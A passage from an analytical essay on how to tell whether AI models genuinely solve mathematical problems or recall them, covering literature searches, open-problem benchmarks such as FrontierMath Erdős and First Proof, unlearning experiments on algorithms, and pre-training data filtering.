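### Searching the literature and comparing proofs

One could still reply that proof checkers were never meant to judge novelty. Experts can search the literature for an earlier solution and compare any they find with the model's proof. Mathematicians have long judged originality this way, and the method exposed the mistaken claims about GPT-5 and problem 333.

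A search can establish that a result is old, since one published solution is enough. It cannot establish that the model recalled the solution, only that it had the opportunity. Failure to find anything is weaker evidence still. Suppose that 60% of the open-listed problems that a model answers already have a solution somewhere, which is close to the eight out of 13 in the DeepMind study, and that a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. The chance that a problem has an earlier solution even though the search found none is then

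(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

A second search would reduce this figure, but probably not by as much as the first, because both would tend to miss the same obscure sources. For example, Marshall Hall mentioned a counterexample to Problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. An author who does not know that a remark answers an Erdős question will not use the words that a searcher would try.

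Human mathematicians rarely publish a result that turns out to be in the literature already. The study suggests that this happens often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are very simple. A literature search is therefore probably more reliable for a famous problem, where specialists have followed every advance for decades. But Buckmaster's drafts were unpublished, so no literature search could have found them.

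Comparing proofs can add evidence when an earlier solution exists. If two proofs share an error, an odd notation or a needless detour, they probably have a common source. A shared formula is harder to interpret, because two solvers who start the same way can reach it without copying. The solution to problem 397, for example, contains the peculiar expression 8k² − 8k + 2, but it follows from a fairly natural start. If a solver puts k and 2k − 2 on one side and k − 1 and 2k on the other, the next step can be to add x to the first side and x − 1 to the second. Because C(x) is always 4 − 2/x times C(x − 1), the two sides then balance only when x is 8k² − 8k + 2.

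If a model's proof differs from an earlier one, the model is less likely to have copied the text, but it may still have taken the main idea. For example, the DeepMind team counts GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 as new, but Kevin Barreto, a team member who was partly responsible for them, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. OpenAI's result on the Euler equations without an outside force is stronger evidence of independent work than a mere difference in presentation, because the pair's result did not include it. An idea from elsewhere could still have helped.

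The comparison also depends on finding the right expert. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof in quantum information theory and wonders whether some broader theory would have made its technique the obvious choice. After about an hour of asking ChatGPT, he still had "no idea", and he appealed to experts who might find the calculations familiar.

The developer has evidence that outside experts lack, including the training data, the prompts and the agents' logs. Live Science reports that Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began. An investigator with access to those records could check whether his sessions entered the training data, and when. If they did, it would still be hard to determine how much they contributed to the proof.

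## Do open and unpublished problems keep the answer out of the training data?

An evaluator can avoid much of the work of finding out whether an answer was in the training data by choosing problems with no published answer. If nobody has solved a problem, no model can have its solution in the training data, and a proof checker can grade the attempts without an answer key. Problems with private solutions work similarly, but graders can compare the attempts with those solutions.

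One of Erdős's oldest questions, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller largest member. For the first n powers of two, the largest member is half of 2ⁿ, and the best published construction had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the question to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which proved in Lean that the answer is no. However small the fraction, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Nobody had answered the question before, so the model cannot have recalled the answer, though it may have recalled some of the techniques.

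### Five complaints about earlier evidence

The question belongs to FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, built with Bloom. AI companies had already announced solutions to several open problems. But the mathematician Terence Tao objected in a 2026 lecture that such evidence had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Tao made four complaints, and Adamczewski and Bloom added the one about comparison:

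- Reporting bias: developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
- Cost: developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- Human help: mathematicians may have steered the model with prompts that nobody has published.
- Contamination: much of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the training data.
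- Comparison: nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so it is unclear which model is better or when models first became able to solve them.

A fixed list of problems, with published rules and the same budget for every model, deals with all of these except contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems to deal with contamination.

Companies have since disclosed somewhat more. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems attempted at 4,000, which gives a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. But OpenAI published its prompts for just ten results, so outsiders cannot see how much people helped with the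 rest.

### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Bloom selected 68 conjectures, covering 65 of the 652 numbered problems that were open on his website in August 2026. He chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised using his whole list as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Well-studied problems are also less likely to have a published solution that nobody has noticed.

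Bloom acknowledges that the selection is subjective. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, so one new idea could in principle settle several of them.

Each conjecture is a Lean statement, and a model solves it by proving either the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. A few might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and no model could solve those. Fifty of the statements come from *Formal Conjectures*. An AI system translated the other 18 into Lean and Bloom reviewed them, though Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain.

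Some questions do not fit this format directly. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes one conjecture for each value. A proof of any one of them would quickly settle the other two.

The model works without network access, but it has Lean, Mathlib, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline copy of 476,000 papers in pure mathematics, none later than 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture. The attempt ends when Comparator accepts a proof or when the model has used $300 of computing or 72 hours.

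### The first scores

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, at a cost of $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247.

With so few successes, the difference between 3% and zero is weak evidence by itself. A model that could solve 3% of such problems would score zero on a set of 68 about one time in eight. Repeated attempts make the difference more convincing. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again, often with larger budgets, and it solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while every other model had failed on both.

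| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The extra attempts raised the total to 5 of the 68 and cost more than $220,000. The official score therefore shows what Astra can do in one attempt for $300, not the limit of its ability. Astra also solved Problem 1 in the official run, but only because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and Epoch AI had assumed a rate about half the real one. At the real price the solution cost $405, which was over the $300 budget, so it did not count.

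The repeated solutions also provide some evidence about where the proofs came from. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments between them, as do the four proofs of problem 126. A model reproducing a memorized proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time. However, the two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same.

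### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

Other benchmarks avoid Lean by asking for an object that a program can check. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For years, 668 was the smallest size for which mathematicians expected such a grid to exist but nobody had found one. There are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try, but a computer can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

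This problem is in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's set of 50 unsolved problems, each with its own verifier. In August 2026, Epoch AI (2026) provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after a researcher from Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, models get four attempts at each problem and may search the web. Allowing search is safer here than with a known theorem because there is no solution to look up. Epoch AI retires a problem once anyone solves it, so Epoch AI does not report a percentage for each model.

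Epoch AI has withdrawn problems from the benchmark for reasons other than the two faulty verifiers. It dropped one because a solution would not have been worth publishing, and another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. It dropped a third, a conjecture about hypergraphs by Will Brian and Paul Larson, after deciding in July 2026 that the problem had not been notable enough to include. That problem had been the first in the set that AI solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Brian and Larson had failed to prove the conjecture in 2019 and that Brian planned to publish the AI's solution.

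Epoch AI has also had trouble deciding who solved a problem. In August, it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a finite group of symmetries, although the team had used AI. One member of the team said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. A month later, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Even when using an open problem rules out a stored solution, it can be unclear how much of the work the model did.

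OpenAI is the only organisation to have bought access to the verifiers. This is less worrying than access to an answer key, because a model trained against a verifier would still have to find the object itself.

HorizonMath, a benchmark by Wang, Motwani and colleagues, works on the same principle and has grown from 101 problems to 113. Its problems require finding exact formulas, better values in optimisation problems, or objects that may not exist. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which describes the benchmark, reports that the automatic checks reduce experts' work but do not replace experts.

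### Formal statements in bulk

The *Formal Conjectures* benchmark contains Lean statements of 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems, along with supporting statements. The solved problems mainly test autoformalisation.

According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection, and it settled nine of them (2.5%). The nine came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four of these as unambiguously resolved. For two of the others, the agent settled only some parts or a variant, and the main problem is still open.

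*OEIS Open* has 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Language models settled 147 of them (30%) with a budget of $50 per conjecture, and 44% of a set of 100 with $200 per conjecture. Access to the mathematical literature did not improve the results.

*OEIS Open* and FrontierMath Erdős both require a Lean proof or disproof of an open conjecture. The success rate was about ten times higher in *OEIS Open*, despite a smaller budget, probably because many of its conjectures are easier. Its developers cannot tell how much attention mathematicians had given these conjectures, and some may be open only because nobody has seriously tried to prove them.

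### Problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not yet published, so the organisers know that each problem has a solution and roughly how long it is. Models answer in ordinary language, and experts grade the proofs.

In the trial round in February 2026, anyone could submit solutions, and Nature reports that there was no independent way to check whether people had helped the models. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were also nearly impossible to check for correctness. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right.

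The third batch, in October 2026, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none.

Astra scored 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős only weeks apart. First Proof did not require Lean, and a mathematician had already found a fairly short solution to each of its problems. Neither percentage means much without a description of the problems and the test conditions.

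The reviewers also graded how well each solution credited earlier work, and found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Even when the final answer is unpublished, the steps towards it may not be original.

A private solution can also leak before the test, for instance if its author presents it in a talk or drafts it with a commercial AI assistant. First Proof can use each batch only once, because it publishes the problems and solutions afterwards. The organisers plan the next batch for January 2027.

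| Benchmark | Problems | Judge | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open conjectures | Lean | 2 solved by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |
| *OEIS Open* | 492 open conjectures | Lean | 147 solved |
| *Formal Conjectures* | 1,642 open conjectures | Lean | 9 of 353 Erdős statements settled in one experiment |
| HorizonMath | 113, mostly unsolved | Programs and a model judge | Six new results |
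| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 unsolved when the set expanded in July 2026 | A program for each problem | No percentages; solved problems retire |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 solved but unpublished | Human experts | Up to 9 solved |

### When problems expire

An open problem protects against recall only until someone publishes a solution. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), which presents another benchmark of open problems, notes that other mathematicians solved two of its problems while the paper was in preparation. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions, less than three months after Bloom selected them. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

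No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so none should have learned these solutions in training. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out every conjecture solved before the model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

This rule removes the problems that turned out to be easiest, so scores will tend to fall. Suppose a future model can solve all 17 of those conjectures and three others, or 29% of the full set. If its training data extend beyond October 2026, only the remaining 51 conjectures count, and it scores 6%. A cutoff date can also miss solutions that a developer's earlier models found privately, so Yao and colleagues also exclude problems based on a model's lineage.

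The label "open" can also be wrong from the start, as it was for eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia answered correctly. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that some of them had been solved years earlier. A long list of obscure problems used for evaluation is likely to include some that have already been solved.

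### The cost of formalisation

Requiring proofs in Lean can hide mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, its proof in ordinary language was 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model that had the same idea but only a $300 budget would probably have scored zero if it had to write the proof in Lean.

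Epoch AI chose not to use Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from formalisation. But that choice excludes most open problems, which ask for a general proof. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for showing that proving a conjecture would also solve a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians may regard such a result as the most that can be said about the conjecture for now.

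### New proofs from known techniques

A model may solve even a truly open problem by combining techniques from its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum from a complete published solution to legitimate research that applies known methods. They warn that even a famously hard problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts may take a long time to recognise which ideas are new.

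The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's October release. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work in another paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He still calls the solutions "deeply creative". The model presumably learned the technique from the literature, but it could not have read there that the technique would solve those two problems.

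As of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Much good human research does the same. Daniel Litt told Scientific American, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." Solving an open problem is strong evidence that a model did not recall the whole answer, but the evaluator still has to read the proof to judge how far the model went beyond what it had memorized.

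## Can a known result be removed from a trained model?

A known result avoids some drawbacks of an open problem, since the evaluator knows that it has a solution and how hard it is, and the test does not expire. But the model was trained on the solution. Training a new model without it is usually too expensive, so researchers have tried unlearning, which means training an existing model further to remove the result.

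Most work on unlearning aims to delete private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Yang proposed using unlearning as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what depends on it. One suggested target is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which finds a word in a text without going back over any of it.

The model has to lose the target's whole forget-closure, which includes every statement, proof and program that expresses the target, paraphrases of these, lemmas that entail it, chains of facts from which a reader could reconstruct it, and other questions with the same answer. The experimenter audits the model before asking it for a new derivation, which Lean or hidden tests will check. In the audit, the experimenter asks paraphrased and multi-step questions, looks for traces of the target in the model's internal activity, and checks that a little retraining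 or a suggestive prompt does not bring the target back. The experimenter also tests unrelated knowledge, in case the training damaged it.

Yang would treat success as evidence that the model can construct knowledge and failure as evidence of a limit. Both interpretations depend on what the experimenter removed.

### Where the forget-closure ends

Taken literally, the definition removes too much. Lean's axioms entail every theorem in Mathlib, including the theorem that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If the forget-closure includes everything that entails the target, it includes the axioms, and the model has nothing left to reason from. Yang avoids this by setting aside some permitted axioms and tools, but gives no rule for which lemmas to include with them.

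The rule cannot come from logic alone, because the axioms already prove every theorem, so given the axioms, any theorem entails any other. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 entails the theorem about primes just as much as the lemma about prime factors does. The lemma matters because it makes the proof much shorter, so the boundary has to depend on how much work remains to prove the theorem.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, worked out the logic for simpler facts. Let K be the facts that a model knows, R a set of inference rules, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K by those rules. If training removes a set of facts U, the model has "deeply" unlearned a fact k only if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R). Suppose k is the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model can deduce this if it knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's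 husband, so the experimenter must also delete one or the other of those facts. The team invented a family network of 100 people. For more than half of the facts in it, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets to delete.

A rediscovery experiment needs a different standard. The target result must still be deducible from what the model knows, but only through a long derivation. If it is not deducible at all, the test is unfair.

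*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what survives deletion. Suppose a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Deleting "tiger" leaves "big", "striped" and "cat", which are enough to define a tiger again, and deleting those too would damage what the model knows about zebras. This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but in a rediscovery experiment the model is supposed to work with the surviving pieces.

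One reasonable boundary is what people knew when the result appeared. When Dijkstra published his algorithm in 1959, people already knew Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a whole network. An experimenter could therefore keep Prim's algorithm and delete only Dijkstra's and later work based on it. But the two are very similar. Both repeatedly add the nearest remaining point, except that Prim's measures distance from the part already connected and Dijkstra's measures it from the starting point. A model that derives Dijkstra's algorithm from Prim's has made a real step, but a much smaller one than inventing the method from nothing.

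### How the algorithm experiment worked

Zhao and colleagues tested Yang's proposal on 20 algorithms and three models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters each, and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. They applied unlearning to each model for one algorithm at a time, which produced 60 separate models.

The training began with about 3,000 examples of the model failing to recognise the algorithm. To make these, the team replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's reply that it did not recognise the term, and then put the real name back.

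Reinforcement learning followed. The model answered 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, some of which gave its name and some of which described a problem that it solves. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave each one a reward r of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the target, and 0 otherwise. The training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

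A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers earned a reward, each of those had an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If none did, every advantage was zero, so the team first taught the model to say that it did not know. They also started each answer with the words "Okay, I remember it", so that the model could not learn to open with a refusal. They used further training on ordinary mathematics and coding to try to preserve its other abilities.

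To audit the models, the team asked about 50 questions on each algorithm. On average, the judge found no knowledge of the target in 96% of the answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 94% from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90% from Gemma. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest or nearly the hardest to remove from all three, with rates of 72%, 82% and 74%.

In the recovery task, each model had to "invent" an algorithm that met limits on time and memory. It made 128 attempts at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general idea, and step-by-step instructions. For Strassen's matrix multiplication method, for example, the general hint was to split each matrix into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications of quarters. The step-by-step hint listed all seven products.

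In each attempt, the model had up to 20 rounds to run code, submit a program and revise it. A program passed if it gave the right output on every test within the time a reference program took plus a tenth of a second. The team also reviewed every passing program by hand. One from Gemma, meant to find the item that fills more than half of a list, checked 64 positions in a fixed pseudorandom sequence. It passed the tests, but an adversary could build a list on which it fails, so the team did not count such programs.

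### What the models recovered

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the 384 attempts without hints succeeded. The table shows what percentage of attempts by Gemma, the largest of the three models, succeeded on selected algorithms.

| Algorithm and task | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint | Original, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
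| Kadane: largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Dijkstra: shortest paths | 52.3 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Prim: cheapest connecting network | 85.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| Moore vote: majority item in a list | 95.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 87.5 | 85.9 |
| KMP: finding a word in a text | 89.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Strassen: fast matrix multiplication | 60.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 62.5 |
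| Manacher: longest palindrome in a text | 94.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 93.8 |
| Stoer–Wagner: cheapest way to split a network | 93.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 93.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

Without hints, the average for Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 80.7% to 30.1%, and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 38.0% to 6.6%. The models were less likely to recover harder algorithms. Using difficulty ratings from a programming website, Zhao and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 easiest algorithms were recovered by at least one model, but no model recovered any of the six rated harder. The one easy algorithm that no model recovered was the Moore vote, which takes only a few lines of code but depends on an unusual trick.

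After a failed submission, a second copy of the unlearned model explained what was wrong without giving the solution. Without this feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers became shorter over successive rounds, and it sometimes gave up or blamed the testing environment. Its average recovery rate was 20.5% without feedback, 30.1% with its own feedback and 36.6% with feedback from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it recovered ten algorithms in all three conditions, so feedback helped it finish programs it could already sometimes find and did not lead it to new ones.

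The team also tried a much weaker intervention that left the weights unchanged. They kept a model from writing an algorithm's name by blocking the tokens that could begin it. This took several rounds, because a model that could not write "Dijkstra" produced misspellings such as "Dijsktra" and "DJikstra". Recovery rates fell by 19% and 21% of their original values in two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and by 28% and 39% in the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B.

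Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on names to retrieve what they have memorized. The size of the effect is uncertain, because blocking a token also prevents its ordinary use. To keep Qwen3-4B-Thinking from naming one shortest-path method, they blocked the token "Short", which the model would also normally use to discuss the problem itself. Averaged over the four models, scores also fell by 3.7 points on a general coding test and 6.0 points on a mathematics test. Blocking the name does not delete the method. With the names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still described picking the node with the smallest current distance, and its program passed.

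### What the failures show

A model that fails after unlearning may be unable to invent the algorithm, or the unlearning may have damaged the model or taught it to avoid the answer.

Zhao and colleagues reply that they excluded the recovery tasks from the unlearning data, and that detailed hints restore much of the lost performance, so the models can still write the programs. The table supports this for the Moore vote, KMP and Strassen's method, on which the unlearned Gemma model with step-by-step hints did about as well as the original or better. The table does not support it for Manacher's algorithm, on which the unlearned model succeeded 15.6% of the time and the original 93.8%, or for Stoer–Wagner, where the gap was even larger. On these two algorithms, the unlearned model often could not carry out the method even with an explanation, so its failure to invent the method is weak evidence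 about its ability to invent.

Unlearning also reduced general ability. Gemma's average score on the AIME25 mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and to 45.6% in the version that had unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of unscrambling text and one of the nine algorithms that no model recovered. The two Qwen models were less affected. However, both had scored zero on Strassen's method without hints even before unlearning, so only Gemma's failure on that method is informative.

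Detailed hints also cannot rule out trained avoidance, because following instructions is a different task from finding the idea. The reward makes such avoidance a particular concern. Under the judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer reveals the target if it correctly states the central step, even when the model presents it "as a fresh derivation". One training question was very close to the recovery task: it asked how to find shortest paths when no link has a negative length. The training therefore penalised the model for deriving the algorithm as well as for recalling it.

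A failed attempt by Qwen3-4B-Thinking is consistent with this. In round 10, the model suggested processing the nodes "in order of current distance", which is most of Dijkstra's idea, but rejected it, writing "But that's for Prim's algorithm". It went back to Bellman–Ford, which had already run out of time, and finally suggested that the task's time requirement was mistaken. An untreated model might make the same mistake, so one attempt isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

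### What the successes show

A success might come from memory that survived the unlearning. In another attempt, the same model found the algorithm in round 4, when it wrote that the time limit could be met "if we don't use a heap". The most common textbook version of Dijkstra's algorithm uses this data structure, so the remark suggests that the model retained some memory of that version. Gemma's result is also hard to count as invention, because the audit found knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in about a quarter of its answers, and Gemma solved the task more often after unlearning than before.

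Because some memory survives, Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent. The bound holds if unlearning only left too much knowledge behind, because a model that never knew the result would then do no better than the unlearned one. But such a model might do better if unlearning also suppressed correct ideas or damaged the unlearned one. The bound is therefore most convincing where the damage seems small, as with the Moore vote in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. That model succeeded in every attempt with detailed instructions and in none without hints, though the reward may still have discouraged the idea.

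The zeros are also imprecise, since a model with a true success rate of 2.3% would still fail all 128 attempts about 5% of the time. The team unlearned each algorithm from each model only once, so nobody knows how much another training run would change the results. Gemma's very different results on two similar algorithms are a reason for caution. It recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88.3% of attempts but Prim's in only 3.1%, even though the training against Prim's did not target Dijkstra's and Gemma needed only to adapt Dijkstra's to recover Prim's.

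### Removed or hidden

Hiding the target result would be enough for a rediscovery experiment if it blocked recall without impairing reasoning. But the model may recover hidden knowledge during a long attempt, so it matters how much of that knowledge remains in the model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal, under which the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. For example, if a model has really unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the answer been 1949.

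To test for this, they unlearned a set of independent facts and then retrained the model on four-fifths of them. The retraining could not teach the model the remaining fifth, because those facts could not be guessed from the others. Accuracy on that fifth still returned to at least 88% of the original model's level for every unlearning method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact, so most of the information had remained in the weights. The definition covers only facts that cannot be derived from other knowledge, so it does not apply directly to an algorithm, which a good enough reasoner could derive.

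Newer experiments also recovered information after unlearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a biology test from 64.8% to 38.9%, and that 25 steps of retraining on similar questions brought it back to 61.0%. The retraining material need not cover the same subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless sentences about other people or things restored forgotten content if the sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones, and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found some recovery after training on unrelated material. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered information without retraining, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity.

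Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed is hard to interpret without knowing how fast a model would learn the material for the first time. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) includes this comparison for networks trained on artificial grammars. After brief training on a changed grammar, the networks relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network learned them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer training. Long training may therefore remove knowledge that short training only suppresses, though these networks had learned far less than a general language model.

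Unlearning can lower a model's accuracy on the questions used for unlearning while barely affecting other questions about the same scientific claims. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer science papers and unlearned only one set. With one method, OLMo-3-7B's exact-answer accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on that set, but only from 89% to 88% on the other. Some methods affected both sets. One cut Llama-3-8B's scores on the two sets for claims from retracted papers from 85% to 33% and from 76% to 13%, but also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%.

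Removing the surrounding facts as well can do more harm. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used family relations from the Harry Potter novels, because a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings can still infer it from who their parents are. They unlearned 100 such facts from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, either alone or with every supporting fact they could find. With two of the five methods, removing all the supporting facts broke every supporting chain in Gemma but also reduced its scores on neighbouring facts and on a reasoning test to zero. Deleting only enough facts to cut each chain kept most of these abilities but left more of the chains usable. Removing a result along with a large set of supporting facts can therefore destroy the reasoning that a rediscovery experiment is meant to measure.

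These models were larger than any to which Zhao and colleagues applied unlearning, but they were not asked to rediscover anything. Nobody has published a full test in which a frontier model unlearns a result and then tries to re-derive it. Outsiders cannot run one on a model whose weights the developer keeps private. The results for models of 4 to 12 billion parameters are a poor guide to what a frontier model could invent, particularly now that frontier models have solved open problems in mathematics.

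### Filtering the data before training

The alternative is to remove the material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched each document for terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document with at least two matches, about 8% of the main training text. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

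The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models the team treated after training. They could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. That is a weakness in a safeguard but useful in a rediscovery experiment, because it means a model can work with the subject once it has the relevant facts.

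Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, since a harmless page may contain one revealing sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

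*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of learning about the unwanted subject during training. This more than doubled resistance to later retraining, compared with filtering alone or with unlearning afterwards. The method would be a poor choice for a rediscovery experiment, though, because a model trained to resist a subject may also resist deriving it. Filtering alone avoids this problem because it removes the target from the training text without training the model against it.

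Filtering out one algorithm is probably harder than filtering out a subject. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas Dijkstra's method can appear as a dozen lines of code that don't name it and use arbitrary variable names. A few missed copies could matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A stricter filter would catch more copies, but would also remove much of the ordinary material on networks that the model needs to derive the method.

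Compute is a further obstacle. Unlearning 20 algorithms one at a time from the same starting model takes 20 fairly short training runs, while filtering each one out of the training data would take 20 full runs. An experimenter could remove all 20 from a single model, but the algorithms share ideas, so the model would lose much of what it needs to rediscover any of them. Training only on text from before a chosen date leaves far less text to learn from, but experimenters don't have to search for individual mentions and can test one model on many later results.

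## What can models trained only on old text rediscover?

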